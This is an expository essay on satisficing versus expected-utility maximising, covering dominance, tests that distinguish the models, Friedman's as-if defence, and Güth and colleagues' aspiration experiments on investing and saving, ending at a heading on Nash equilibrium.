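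Other evidence for targets comes from how drivers respond to losing a fare they expected. According to *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows*, drivers who lost a fare tried to make up for it. Those with flexible hours tended to work longer, and those who could earn more per hour did so by taking shorter breaks, accepting more jobs or driving to busier places. A driver without a target would have less reason to do this, since a missed passenger doesn't make the next hour of work more valuable.

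Even if drivers have targets, they may not be satisficers. In most of this research, the target is a reference point in a utility function, and the driver maximises that function by weighing another hour's earnings against her tiredness. She would stop short of her target if she were tired enough, and drive past it if the next fare were good enough. A satisficing driver would stop because she had reached her target. The taxi drivers that Artinger and colleagues studied came closer to satisficing, since most seemed to stop at a fixed level of hours or income.

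Some targets come from a definite need, like the house seller's $15,000 loan. *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply* found that bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya worked towards the cash they needed that day and became more likely to stop once they had it. The study estimates that they would earn 5% more by working the same number of hours every day. It also found that drivers whose hours varied more had worse health.

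## Which choices each model allows and what would count against it

A taxi driver who goes home after earning $200 may be a satisficer or a maximiser. To tell the models apart, we need choices that one of them allows and the other rules out. We can find some even if we don't know what probabilities the agent has in mind.

### Options that no other option beats

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. An option is prior-free optimal if no other available option dominates it. Güth calls it "prior-free" because the definition doesn't use a prior, meaning the probabilities someone assigns to the scenarios before she learns which one occurs. The idea comes from Pareto efficiency in welfare economics, with scenarios in place of people. A distribution is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing.

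Every way the investor can divide her 100 between a bond and a risky asset is prior-free optimal, because moving money from one to the other always raises her payoff in one scenario and lowers it in the other. If she can also hold cash, which repays 1 per unit, any portfolio that includes cash is dominated, since the same money in the bond would repay 1.05 per unit in both a boom and a slump.

A maximiser who gives every scenario some probability always picks a prior-free optimal option. To see why, suppose she picks *c* although *d* dominates it. The difference in expected utility between the two is

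*EU(d) − EU(c) = p<sub>1</sub>[u(U<sub>1</sub>(d)) − u(U<sub>1</sub>(c))] + … + p<sub>n</sub>[u(U<sub>n</sub>(d)) − u(U<sub>n</sub>(c))].*

Because *d* never does worse than *c*, none of the brackets is negative, and at least one is positive. All the probabilities are positive, so the sum is positive. So *d* has a higher expected utility than *c*, and the maximiser can't have chosen *c*.

The proof assumes that more money is always better for her. A maximiser who cares only about reaching 110 might leave some cash idle, as long as she still gets 110 in a boom. The proof also fails if she assigns zero probability to a scenario. If she is certain of a boom, she is indifferent between two funds that both repay 140 in a boom, even if one repays 70 in a slump and the other 60.

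The second relation is that if there are finitely many options and at least one meets a satisficer's aspirations, then some prior-free optimal option also meets them. If an option that meets the aspirations is dominated, the option that dominates it meets them too, because it does at least as well in every scenario. We can therefore keep moving from a dominated option to one that dominates it, and every option we reach will meet the aspirations. Each move increases the sum of the results across the scenarios, so we never return to an earlier option, and since there are finitely many, we eventually reach one that nothing dominates.

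With infinitely many options, this can fail. Suppose someone can ask for any sum below 100 and will get it. Many sums meet an aspiration of 50, but none is prior-free optimal, because she could always have asked for slightly more.

### Satisfactory but dominated

A satisficer can therefore find a prior-free optimal option if her aspirations can be met and she has finitely many options, but the model doesn't require her to look for it. Suppose the investor wants at least 91 in a slump and 112 in a boom. The first portfolio she thinks of is 10 in cash, 60 in the bond and 30 in the risky asset. She accepts it because it gives her 94 in a slump and 115 in a boom. If she had put the 10 into the bond instead of cash, she would have had 94.5 in a slump and 115.5 in a boom.

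She could waste much more than this. With 70 in cash, 30 in the risky asset and nothing in the bond, she gets exactly 91 and 112. She would never learn from checking these payoffs against her aspirations that she had overlooked the bond.

Only more ambitious aspirations would rule out such waste. If she wanted 94.5 and 115.5, the only portfolio that meets both would be 70 in the bond and 30 in the risky asset. This would be optimal satisficing, because she couldn't raise either level without lowering the other. *Satisficing and (un)bounded rationality* (Güth, 2010) treats rationality as an unlikely border case of satisficing. If so, a prior-free optimal choice is no evidence against satisficing, while a dominated choice is evidence against maximising.

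The table shows four portfolios and the kind of agent who could have chosen each. The maximiser prefers more money and considers both scenarios possible, and the satisficer wants 91 and 112.

| Cash | Bond | Risky asset | Slump | Boom | Who could have chosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 94.5 | 115.5 | Either |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 105 | Only the maximiser |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 94 | 115 | Only the satisficer |
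| 50 | 50 | 0 | 102.5 | 102.5 | Neither |

A maximiser may still pick the third portfolio by mistake, for example because she forgot about the cash. If we point out the better portfolio, she should switch at once. The satisficer may switch too, since she loses nothing by it, but her aspirations don't require it.

To classify the second portfolio, we had to know the satisficer's aspiration levels. Güth points out that researchers can test prior-free optimality using only choices, but need aspirations as well to test satisficing. Aspirations alone are enough to tell whether a profile is satisfiable.

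### What each model predicts

We can also change the agent's situation and see whether her choice changes. In this table, the satisficer's aspiration levels stay the same.

| Change or observation | Intentional maximiser | Intentional satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of a boom rises from 0.55 to 0.60 | Doubles her risky investment from 30 to 60 (logarithmic utility) | Need not change anything |
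| A better option appears after she has decided but before she commits herself | Switches to it | Keeps the option she has accepted |
| The options appear in a different order | Chooses the same option if she examines them all | May choose a different one, because she takes the first acceptable option |
| The stakes rise but the cost of search does not | Searches longer | Searches no longer than before |
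| She receives only the levels she has stated, provided her choice reaches them | States levels equal to the results she expects, leaving no slack | May leave slack |

The first test works only if the change in probability is enough to alter the maximiser's choice. A rise from 0.40 to 0.45 is not, because she would still keep all her money in the bond. The satisficer may use probabilities to set her aspiration levels, so researchers should record those levels before announcing the new probability and check afterwards whether she has changed them.

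For the second test, suppose the investor has settled on 75 in the bond and 25 in the risky asset when the bank offers an otherwise identical bond that repays 1.06. Her old plan is now dominated, because the new bond would bring her 0.75 more in either scenario. Any maximiser who prefers more money should give up the old bond, whatever her probabilities and her attitude to risk. A maximiser with logarithmic utility who thinks a boom has probability 0.55 would also cut her risky investment from 30 to about 22. A satisficer who wants 91 and 112 can ignore the offer. Her aspirations may rise if good offers keep coming, so the test is clearest with a single offer shortly after she has decided.

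Order also affects what maximisers choose when search takes time or effort, so researchers who use this test need to know what people looked at and in what order. *A Satisficing Choice Model* therefore uses an experiment that records both participants' search and their choices, and models the two together.

Higher stakes make the maximiser search longer because each further offer could be worth more. The piano seller whose offers ranged from 0 to 100, and who paid 2 for each, accepted anything from 80. If she sells a grand piano for which offers range from 0 to 1,000, and still pays 2 for each, she does best to accept anything from about 937. She then holds out for 94% of the highest possible price instead of 80%, and needs about 16 offers on average instead of 5. A satisficer who always wants 80% of the highest possible price would accept anything from 800 and still need only 5 offers on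 average.

Some aspirations don't grow with the stakes at all. If the investor has 1,000 instead of 100 but still needs only 91 and 112, any division between the bond and the risky asset meets both aspirations. The maximiser with logarithmic utility would still put 30% into the risky asset.

The last test uses a payment rule from Güth's experiments. Under this rule, the satisficer who puts 25 into the risky asset gives up whatever her investment earns beyond the 91 and 112 she asked for. Di Cagno and colleagues call this "burning money". A maximiser who is sure of her arithmetic would have no reason to do it. One who is unsure might leave a small margin, since under this rule she gets nothing extra if she asks for slightly too much. A small margin is therefore weaker evidence against maximising than a large one.

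### How much choices can tell us

Most data on decisions show only what people chose. If we may pick any utility function, these data rarely contradict maximisation. Suppose someone can have 10 in a boom and nothing in a slump, nothing in a boom and 10 in a slump, or 4 in both. A maximiser of expected money would never take the third option, because whatever the chance of a boom, one of the other options is worth at least 5 on average. But if her utility is the square root of the amount, and a boom and a slump are equally likely, the third option has an expected utility of 2 and the others only 1.58.

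For any prior-free optimal option on a finite list, we can find probabilities and a utility function that make it the best option. We curve the utility function so sharply that falling just short of one of the chosen option's results loses more utility than any improvement gains, and adjust the probabilities so that this holds across scenarios. If we know neither the decision-maker's probabilities nor her utility function, a single choice can contradict maximisation only if it is dominated. Satisficing is even more permissive, because we can fit any single choice by making up aspiration levels afterwards.

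Repeated choices are more informative than a single choice, but they may still not distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser. If a satisficer always looks through the options in the same order, we can invent a utility function that ranks the acceptable options above the others, and ranks acceptable options higher the earlier she sees them. A maximiser with this function would make exactly the same choices. If the order varies and nobody records it, we can explain any choices by saying that every option was acceptable and she took the first one she saw.

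Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, work out what a researcher can learn when someone chooses many times from the same sets of options. They assume her preferences are fixed and her search order varies at random. Suppose a café customer sometimes chooses the soup and sometimes the curry from the same menu. If she is a satisficer, she must find both acceptable. She should then sometimes choose the soup from any menu that includes it, because she will sometimes notice it first. If she never chooses it when there is also a stew, she is not a satisficer of this kind. When a satisficer finds nothing on the menu acceptable, she reads all of it and chooses the best dish, as a maximiser would.

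Choices can count against satisficing, but they may not be able to favour it over maximising. Aguiar and colleagues find that if the probabilities of the different search orders are the same for every menu, satisficing is a special case of random utility, in which a maximiser's tastes vary from one occasion to the next. Any choices that fit this kind of satisficing would then also fit a maximiser who prefers soup on some days and curry on others.

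Small errors make the two models even harder to tell apart. For the maximiser who thinks a boom has probability 0.55, investing 20 or 40 instead of the ideal 30 is only as bad as losing 0.06 for certain, so a slightly careless maximiser could choose any investment that a satisficer with levels of 91 and 112 finds acceptable. *The better toolbox* (Di Cagno, Güth and Sillari) discusses this problem in general terms. When pay-offs hardly vary around the optimum, a theory can predict people's earnings well even if it predicts their actions badly.

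Researchers can also rescue maximisation by adding motives to the utility function. Güth and Kliemt describe experiments in which two people earn a sum together and one of them divides it. A divider who cared only about money would keep it all, but people typically share, often in proportion to the work each has done. We could say that they are maximising a utility function that includes a dislike of unequal results. Güth and Kliemt accept this as a respectable explanation if the same motive also predicts behaviour in other situations. If there is no independent evidence of the motive, they compare the explanation to saying that opium makes smokers sleepy because it has the power to make people sleepy.

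One remedy is to record people's provisional choices as well as their final ones. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that someone may choose a worse option because she doesn't know about a better one. They show which patterns of provisional choices are consistent with sequential search, and which with stopping at a fixed level of utility. The experiment with sums of money applied this method, which can show the level at which people stop but not why they stop there.

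### Friedman's defence of as-if maximisation

Many economists would reply that it doesn't matter how people reason. Milton Friedman made the best-known case for this view in 1953. He argued that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum accurately predicts how long a compact ball takes to fall from a roof, but fails for a feather. The air pressure is the same in both cases, so we have to try the formula out to learn where it works.

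Friedman's most famous example is an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by assuming that he knows the mathematical formulas for the paths of the balls and calculates instantly. He does neither, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't achieve much the same result in some other way. Friedman thought that firms similarly behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and calculated what would be most profitable. He gave little weight to what business people say about their decisions, and compared questioning them with asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

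Friedman appealed to competition to explain why firms should behave this way. A firm might follow a habit or act at random, but if it happens to do what a well-informed maximiser would, it will prosper and expand. If it doesn't, it will lose money and eventually close, unless outside support keeps it going.

This argument supports maximisation only as a description of behaviour. Competition rewards results, whatever the intentions behind them, and it doesn't always reward even people who succeed in maximising what they care about. In an extension of the investor example, two investors each start with 100 and reinvest everything every year for twenty years, eleven of which are booms. One aims to maximise her expected wealth, so she puts everything into the risky asset. The other is a satisficer who always wants at least 94.5% of her money back in a slump and 115.5% in a boom, so she puts 30%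 into the risky asset and the rest into the bond each year. The maximiser ends up with about 163 and the satisficer with about 293.

The maximiser has made no mistake, because her plan has the higher average result. But that average depends on a few very lucky sequences of booms, and over most long sequences she will fall behind the satisficer. Competition for funds would therefore favour the satisficer, and an economist who saw only the survivors might conclude that they were maximising logarithmic utility.

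Güth and Kliemt accept that behaviour can be so well adapted that an omniscient maximiser sometimes couldn't do better. They reply that this apparent optimality itself needs explaining, and that the explanation will probably be learning or selection. Friedman came close to this view in another example. He suggested that leaves grow on a tree as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, but he preferred the explanation that leaves grow better where there is more sun, because it fits into a more general theory and doesn't involve leaves trying to do anything.

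Friedman's argument is strong for predictions in a stable environment. An equilibrium model correctly predicted how average used-car prices vary with the number of offers, although the dealers didn't set their prices the way the model assumed. Friedman's argument is weaker when circumstances change, because the process that produced good results before may not produce them again. The two piano sellers behaved alike only until advertising became more expensive.

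In his talk on methodological dualism, Güth argues that as-if explanations also offer no basis for improving decisions through teaching or advice. An investor doesn't learn how to choose a portfolio from hearing that successful investors behave as if they had solved an equation.

### Does as-if satisficing fare any better?

Researchers who assume that people satisfice, and then infer aspiration levels from their choices, are also giving an as-if explanation. Di Cagno, Güth and Sillari acknowledge this, and call any method that infers motives from choices a "revealed motive approach", whether the motives are preferences or aspirations.

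Güth and Kliemt's reply also applies here. A car dealer who cuts his prices every month because his predecessor did may produce the same price records as one who waits for a buyer at his aspiration level. Calling both of them satisficers describes the pattern in their prices but doesn't explain what causes it.

Even a genuine aspiration level needs explaining. Di Cagno, Güth and Sillari complain that economists who explain outcomes by preferences and beliefs only replace the question "why such outcomes?" with the question of why people have those preferences and beliefs. The same objection applies to aspirations, since we can ask why someone wants 91 in a slump. A debt of 91 is a good answer, but saying only that she wants 91 explains no more than saying that she prefers it.

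Intentional satisficing is easier to test in practice than intentional maximising, though this does not make it more likely to be true. Few people could write down their utility function, but many can say, before choosing, what minimum they would accept.

### Recording the deliberation

Güth (2021), in *(Un)bounded rationality of decision deliberation*, proposes that researchers observe how people deliberate as well as what they decide. He admits that the theory of bounded rationality is still incomplete and can't yet predict, for instance, which scenarios someone will consider or what levels she will set. He suggests that researchers ask participants directly for such information until the theory can predict it.

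In Güth and his co-authors' procedure, a computer program guides participants through each step of a satisficer's deliberation, from listing scenarios to confirming a choice, and the researchers see every attempt and revision. Güth and Ploner (2017), in *Mentally perceiving how means achieve ends*, add that an agent first needs something harder to observe, some idea of how her choice and the circumstances together cause the results.

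Güth and Kliemt discuss several other ways to follow people's reasoning:

- Participants can think aloud while they decide. At least two experts then classify the transcripts independently, so that the result depends less on one reader's interpretation.
- Two people can decide as a team, so that they have to explain their reasons to each other.
- With software called Mouselab, participants open boxes on the screen to see the facts they need, and the computer records which boxes they open and when.

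Mouselab could provide a simple test of how the investor chooses. If she never opens the box containing the probability of a boom, she can't have used that probability to calculate expected utility. If she opens it, she may have weighted the results by the probability, used it to set her aspirations, or ignored it.

These methods partly avoid Friedman's objection about the octogenarians, because they record what people do and say while they are deciding, not how they explain it years later. But asking people about their deliberation may change it, a drawback that Di Cagno, Güth and Sillari acknowledge and accept in exchange for the additional data. This may be a serious problem for comparing the two models. A program that has participants enter an aspiration level for each scenario, but gives them no place to enter a weighted average, could make a maximiser look like a satisficer, or even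 turn her into one for the duration of the experiment.

There is some evidence that the procedure affects what people choose. In the investment experiment by Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues, about 35% of choices were prior-free optimal when participants chose directly, but only 16% were when participants first had to state aspirations. The two groups were also paid by different rules, so stating aspirations may not be the only cause of the difference.

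Researchers could pay two groups by the same rule and ask only one about its aspirations, to see whether the question changes its choices. Güth and Kliemt suggest a similar check for teams. If teams and individuals choose in much the same way, talking has probably not distorted the decisions much. But these checks compare only choices, and two groups can make the same choices for different reasons. A better design might offer every participant both a calculator for weighted averages and a space to note minimum results, without requiring anyone to use either. These tools would still suggest ways of deciding, but they would no longer favour one model over the other.

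## Experiments that record aspirations as well as choices

Güth and his co-authors have asked participants to state their aspirations in a series of experiments on investing and saving. The stated aspirations did not affect participants' pay in the early experiments, but did in later ones.

### Aspirations that did not affect pay

Fellner-Röhling, Güth and Maciejovsky (2005), in *Satisficing in Financial Decision Making*, had participants divide money between a bond and a risky asset. Before investing, each participant stated the lowest return she wanted to guarantee and a higher return she would regard as a success. A third level, the return from putting everything into the bond, lies between the two. For the investor with 100, the three levels might be 91, 105 and 112. If she wanted to guarantee 104, she could take hardly any risk, while someone content with 80 could take a lot. The researchers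 could then compare each portfolio with its owner's stated levels and separate people who satisficed from those who could have but did not.

Güth reports that in such studies usually no more than half of the participants satisficed, and almost nobody chose optimally. *Satisficing in Portfolio Selection* (Güth, 2007) describes the approach as partly "poorly confirmed" by the data and infers that people need practice, as well as teaching or advice, before they satisfice well.

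Half is low for a model of how people ordinarily decide. But stated aspirations are hard to interpret when they don't affect participants' pay. A participant whose investment misses her stated levels may have reported her hopes instead of her minimum, or lowered her levels before she invested without reporting it. She may also be a maximiser who answered the question out of politeness and then ignored her answer. These studies do show that such aspirations are an unreliable guide to what people will choose.

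If people don't satisfice spontaneously, perhaps they can learn to. In *Is Satisficing Absorbable?*, Güth, Levati and Ploner (2006) took participants through the satisficing procedure for several investment decisions and then left them free to use it or not. A theory is "absorbable" if people still behave as it describes once they know about it. The results supported the absorbability of satisficing "to some extent". Some participants may have kept to the procedure only because they had just practised it, so the experiment is better evidence of whether people accept satisficing as advice than of how they decide without it.

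### Paying people to meet their aspirations

In *Scenario-Based Satisficing in Saving*, Güth, Levati and Ploner (2007) asked participants to decide how much to spend and how much to save without knowing whether their "life" in the experiment would be short or long, or whether their future income would be low or high. This gave four scenarios. Someone who saves a lot is well prepared for a long life on a low income, but if her life is short, she has cut her spending unnecessarily.

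Participants stated an aspiration for each scenario and chose a plan. One group earned only what they aspired to, and only if their plan achieved it. In a control group, aspirations had no effect on pay. Güth reports that nearly everyone in the first group satisficed after the first round, while the control group satisficed less. The published version, *An experimental analysis of satisficing in saving decisions* (2009), adds that the aspirations were "rather far from what optimality suggests".

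Güth concludes that researchers should pay for aspirations just as they pay for other choices. The payment may well have made participants take the question more seriously. But it also made meeting their aspirations profitable, which gives a maximiser the same reason to meet them as a satisficer has. Suppose our investor puts 30 into the risky asset under this rule. If she has asked for 94.5 in a slump and 115.5 in a boom, she earns whichever amount applies. If she has asked for 95 in a slump, she earns nothing when a slump comes. A maximiser who can calculate would therefore meet her stated levels every time, so both models predict a satisficing rate close to 100%.

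Slack, the amount by which a result exceeds the aspiration, is a better test, because a maximiser should leave none. Güth makes a related point in defence of the rule. He grants that it changes the decision, but argues that participants could still choose optimal plans and optimal aspirations, and don't.

### Eighteen investments, each made twice

The most detailed experiment of this kind is the one by Di Cagno and colleagues. They recruited 302 students at Luiss University in Rome and gave each of them 18 investment tasks in random order, followed by the same 18 in a new random order. The students belonged to four groups:

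| | Told the probability of a boom | Not told the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an investment directly | Group 1 | Group 2, who first guessed the probability |
| Stated aspirations first | Group 3 | Group 4 |

A participant's investment did not earn her money directly. It determined her chance of receiving €14 instead of €4 in one randomly selected round, on top of a €4 fee for taking part. With only two possible payments, an expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money to less should simply make the chance of €14 as large as possible, whether or not she normally dislikes risk. (Selten and two colleagues had reported in 1999 that such lotteries do not make people neutral towards risk. Di Cagno and colleagues reply that this finding is itself evidence against expected utility theory.)

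In each task the participant had an endowment *e* and put an amount *i* of it into a risky asset. The rest went into a bond that repaid *c* per unit. In a slump she lost the risky investment, and in a boom it repaid *e* − *i* per unit, so the rate of return fell as she invested more. Her chance of winning €14 was

(*e* − *i*)*c* in a slump, and (*e* − *i*)(*c* + *i*) in a boom, but never more than 1.

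In one task, the endowment was 2, the bond repaid 0.22 and the probability of a boom was 0.66. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a boom were less likely.

| Risky investment | Chance of €14 in a boom | Chance of €14 in a slump | Overall chance | Overall chance if a boom had probability 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| 0.20 | 76% | 40% | 63% | 54% |
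| 0.41 | 100% | 35% | 78% | 61% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 22% | 73% | 53% |
| 1.60 | 73% | 9% | 51% | 34% |

The best investment is 0.41, the smallest that makes €14 certain in a boom. Every larger investment is dominated, because reducing it to 0.41 would raise the chance of €14 in a slump without lowering it in a boom. Every investment from 0 to 0.41 is prior-free optimal, because investing less raises that chance in a slump but lowers it in a boom.

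A maximiser should invest 0.41 because, just below that point, investing 0.01 more raises her chance by almost a full percentage point in a boom and lowers it by only 0.22 points in a slump. Di Cagno and colleagues state that the best choice does not depend on the probability of a boom. This is true for the probabilities they used, but in the task above, someone who gave a boom less than about a 19% chance should invest less than 0.41. In every task, the smallest investment that guarantees €14 in a boom is best for anyone who puts the chance of a boom at one in four or higher. The participants who guessed the probability put it at about 0.55 on average, while the true average was 0.29. Both averages are above one in four, so the participants' optimism can't explain poor choices.

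The design therefore rules out most of the usual ways to reconcile choices with maximisation. An unusual attitude to risk or an odd belief about booms can't explain why a participant invests 1.00 in this task, and neither can a concern for fairness, since nobody else's pay is affected.

### How often participants chose a dominated investment

Participants moved a slider, and columns on the screen showed their chance of winning €14 in each market condition, so they did not have to do any algebra. They could try up to six positions within a minute before confirming one.

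In three of the 18 tasks the bond repaid nothing, so participants had no chance of winning €14 in a slump. In two of these tasks, the optimal investments covered about 75% and 87% of the slider, so choosing one was not very demanding, and most choices were optimal. Few were optimal in the third task, which had a single best investment. The table covers the other 15 tasks. The loss is the best overall chance of winning €14 minus the chance that the chosen investment would give if aspirations did not affect pay.

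| | Undominated choices, first time | Undominated choices, second time | Average loss, first time | Average loss, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice, probability known | 32% | 45% | 9.5 points | 5.7 points |
| Direct choice, probability unknown | 25% | 36% | 8.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Aspirations first, probability known | 16% | 18% | 15.0 points | 12.9 points |
| Aspirations first, probability unknown | 15% | 15% | 16.1 points | 14.2 points |

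Even in the most successful group, more than half of the choices were still dominated the second time. If we assume that each person chose exactly what they wanted, maximisation describes these choices poorly.

But people who moved the slider at random would have done far worse, because the undominated investments covered only about 5% of it on average. The first two groups' errors also cost them little. A loss of 5.7 percentage points in the chance of an extra €10 is worth 57 cents, and only one round counted.

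Some dominated choices may come from a maximiser who can't place the slider precisely. In the task above, investing 0.45 instead of 0.41 costs her about 3 cents on average, while investing 0.37 costs her about 22 cents, because €14 is then no longer certain in a boom. If she is unsure where the boom column reaches the top, she should aim slightly too high, and Di Cagno and colleagues would count her choice as dominated. They did find that the most common deviations from the best investment were close to zero in all four groups.

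This explanation works only for small excesses. To identify larger ones, we can compare choices with the investment that would be best if chances could rise above 100%, which is 0.83 in the task above. Someone who did the algebra but forgot the limit might choose 0.83. Of the direct choices made the second time, 16% were higher than 0.83 when participants knew the probability and 10% when they didn't. Among participants who had to state aspirations, the figure was 43% whether or not they knew the probability.

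### How much participants asked for

Participants in the two aspiration groups began each round by stating what chance of winning €14 would satisfy them in a boom and in a slump. They then chose an investment with the slider. If the investment gave at least the chance they had stated for the market condition that occurred, they had the stated chance of winning €14. If it gave less, they received €4.

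Suppose a participant in the task with an endowment of 2 invests 0.41 and has asked for a 70% chance in a boom and a 20% chance in a slump. Her investment could give her 100% and 35%, but she receives only what she asked for, so her overall chance is 53%. It would have been 78% if she had asked for everything her investment offered. If she had asked for 100% and 40%, she would have failed in a slump, and her overall chance would have been 66%.

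The next table compares the stated levels with what the chosen investments would bring. The shares come from the paper's counts of choices, because its printed percentages for slack and missed levels divide each phase's count by the total for both phases, which halves them.

| | Probability known, first time | Probability known, second time | Probability unknown, first time | Probability unknown, second time |
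|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met both levels | 77% | 81% | 80% | 83% |
| Boom: more than asked for | 96.6% | 96.4% | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| Boom: exactly what they asked for | 0.6% | 1.3% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Boom: less than asked for | 2.8% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Slump: more than asked for | 77.4% | 82.0% | 80.3% | 83.9% |
| Slump: exactly what they asked for | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slump: less than asked for | 22.6% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 16.1% |
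| Average slack in a boom, if level met | 31 points | 30 points | 30 points | 25 points |
| Average slack in a slump, if level met | 21 points | 23 points | 17 points | 15 points |

Most failures concerned the slump. Some participants may have asked for more than any investment could give them. In our task, for example, nobody can have more than a 44% chance in a slump, so a participant who asked for 50% had to ask for less or give up on the slump.

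The slack is more surprising. The two payments differed by €10, so a slack of 30 points in a boom cost €3 on average, several times as much as the typical mistake in a direct choice. Rounding doesn't explain it, because participants left slack of at least 2.5 points in at least three-quarters of choices for a boom and more than half for a slump.

Di Cagno and colleagues suggest that participants didn't fully trust their reading of the task and gave up some of their chance to guard against mistakes. People who left a lot of slack in one market condition also tended to leave a lot in the other, as we would expect if some are more cautious than others. A cautious maximiser might also leave slack. In a slump, the columns were only partly filled, and participants had to convert the height of the filled part into a number.

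Caution is a less convincing explanation for the levels participants stated for the boom. In about 80% of choices, the investment made €14 certain in a boom, so the column was full and there was nothing to estimate. Yet participants who made such choices had asked for only 67% to 74% on average. They could also see their mistake, because a line on the screen marked the level they had stated. They could revise their levels once in each round, but did so in only 25% to 39% of rounds. A maximiser who noticed a full column and a line well below the top would have raised the line.

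In a boom, participants who didn't know the probability reduced their slack from 30 to 25 points with experience, but those who knew it hardly changed theirs. The behaviour of the informed participants is the best evidence in the experiment against intentional maximisation. It fits a satisficer who wants a chance of about 70%, sees that she has it, and moves on. It fits Simon's satisficer less well, since he raises his aspiration level when success comes easily.

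The instructions may have contributed to the slack. Participants were asked what chance "would make you satisfied", and someone could answer sincerely without realising that she was also setting her own pay. The worked example in the translated instructions also contains errors. With an endowment of 3, a bond that repays 0.29 and a risky investment of 1, it gives the chance of €14 as about 80% in a boom and 50% in a slump. The experiment's own formulas give 100% and 58%. The participant in the example asks for 60% in a boom and 50% in a slump. She is said to succeed easily in the boom but fail in the slump, although 58% exceeds the 50% she asked for. Anyone who studied this example could easily have concluded that it was normal to ask for much less than the investment offered and risky to ask for nearly all of it.

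### Why stating aspirations made investments worse

One likely reason is mental load. Participants who stated aspirations had to make three decisions instead of one and keep track of how each affected the others.

In their announced follow-up, *Behavioral patterns and reduction of sub-optimality*, Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the data participant by participant. They checked, among other things, whether the last movement of the slider brought the investment closer to the best one. When participants chose directly, it did so in 71% to 72% of cases the first time they faced a task and 75% to 77% the second time. When they first had to state aspirations, the figures were between 49% and 58%, not much better than chance. Participants who stated aspirations also learned less from repetition. When they faced a task again, they moved further above the best investment in six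 or seven of the 15 tasks on average, compared with three or four for those who chose directly.

Di Cagno and colleagues attribute these differences to the extra mental effort, but the pay rule could produce them even if stating aspirations took no effort. The participant above who asked for 70% in a boom and 20% in a slump can meet both levels with any investment from about 0.17 to 1.09. All of these investments give her the same overall chance of 53%, although almost three-quarters of the range lies above 0.41 and is therefore dominated. Unless she intends to raise her levels, she has no reason to move the slider closer to 0.41, whether she is a maximiser or a satisficer.

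Dominated investments therefore mean different things in the two halves of the experiment. A participant who chose directly and invested 1.00 gave up part of her chance. One who had already asked for 70% and 20% lost nothing more by investing 1.00, because she had given up part of her chance by asking for so little. For the aspiration groups, the slack is a better measure of how far participants were from maximising than the share of undominated investments.

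If researchers instead paid everyone the full result of their investment, the recorded slider positions would show whether people stop once they reach their stated aspiration levels. A maximiser would keep adjusting the slider, while a satisficer would have no reason to continue.

### Do people aim at the best outcome?

Di Cagno and colleagues conclude from their results that participants "do not generate their choices by anticipating their expected consequences". They think the findings undermine the idea that people aim at the best outcome when they deliberate about consequences.

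The results rule out a maximiser who makes no mistakes. They are also hard to explain with stable preferences and a little random error, because the slack is large and nearly always in the same direction.

The data on direct choices don't support such a strong conclusion about what people were aiming for. The follow-up identifies participants who usually moved the slider towards the best investment and usually changed their investment in the right direction from one task to the next. Of the 78 participants who knew the probability and chose directly, 56 met both criteria the second time. Their average chance of winning €14 was 77%, and the highest possible average was 80%. In the group that didn't know the probability, 45 of 78 met the criteria and did equally well. Their success partly follows from the criteria, since people who keep moving towards the best investment tend to end up near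 it. Still, we would expect this behaviour from people who wanted the best outcome and were learning how to find it.

The results also do not show that people choose without anticipating consequences. Satisficers anticipate consequences too, so if participants ignored them, intentional satisficing would be just as wrong as intentional maximising. The experiment can test whether people combine the consequences into a single value and look for the highest, but it is not a sensitive test, because a participant could find the best investment without any averaging by choosing the smallest one that filled the boom column.

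The satisficing rate supports the rival model only weakly. In the follow-up, Di Cagno and colleagues write that nearly all participants became satisficers, but admit in a footnote that the pay rule is "partly responsible". Half or fewer of the participants satisficed in the earlier studies without such a rule, which suggests that the rule explains much of the result.

In *Experimental evidence of behavioral improvement by learning and intermediate advice*, Di Cagno, Güth and Pace (2021) tested how participants respond when they learn that they could do better. Participants faced 15 such tasks, repeated in successive phases. Between phases, the experimenters told them that a less risky investment could improve their chances in one market condition without reducing them in the other. An intentional maximiser should act on this advice, while a satisficer who has already met their aspiration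 levels can ignore it.

Participants came significantly closer to the best investment on average after the advice. The advice did not increase the share of optimal choices beyond what experience alone achieved, but it increased the share of satisficing ones. Since it did not reveal the best investment in any particular task, participants may have wanted the free gain without being able to find the exact point. Their response suggests that at least some earlier dominated choices were mistakes they were willing to correct. The rise in satisficing is harder to interpret, because a safer investment also makes it easier to meet a given aspiration for a slump, whatever the participant is trying to achieve.

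## Decisions that depend on what others do

The investor's choice doesn't affect whether a boom comes. But a seller with a competitor is in what game theorists call a game, because the competitor is also deciding and may be trying to guess what she will do.

Suppose two sellers bring the same product to a market. They have no costs, and the price is 24 minus the total number of units they bring. If one seller brings *x* units and her rival brings *y*, she earns (24 − *x* − *y*)*x*. She has to choose *x* before she knows *y*, which she thinks might be 6, 8 or 10.

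| She brings | Her profit if he brings 6 | If he brings 8 | If he brings 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72 | 60 | 48 |
| 7 | 77 | 63 | 49 |
| 8 | 80 | 64 | 48 |
| 9 | 81 | 63 | 45 |
| 10 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

A maximiser needs a probability for each column. If she thinks the three are equally likely, she brings 8 units and expects to earn 64 on average. A satisficer might want at least 75, 60 and 45 in the three columns, and would then accept 7, 8 or 9 units. In *Satisficing Players* (Güth, 2013), the satisficer reasons in the same steps as the satisficing investor, except that her scenarios include what the other players might do as well as chance events.

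### Correct beliefs and Nash equilibrium

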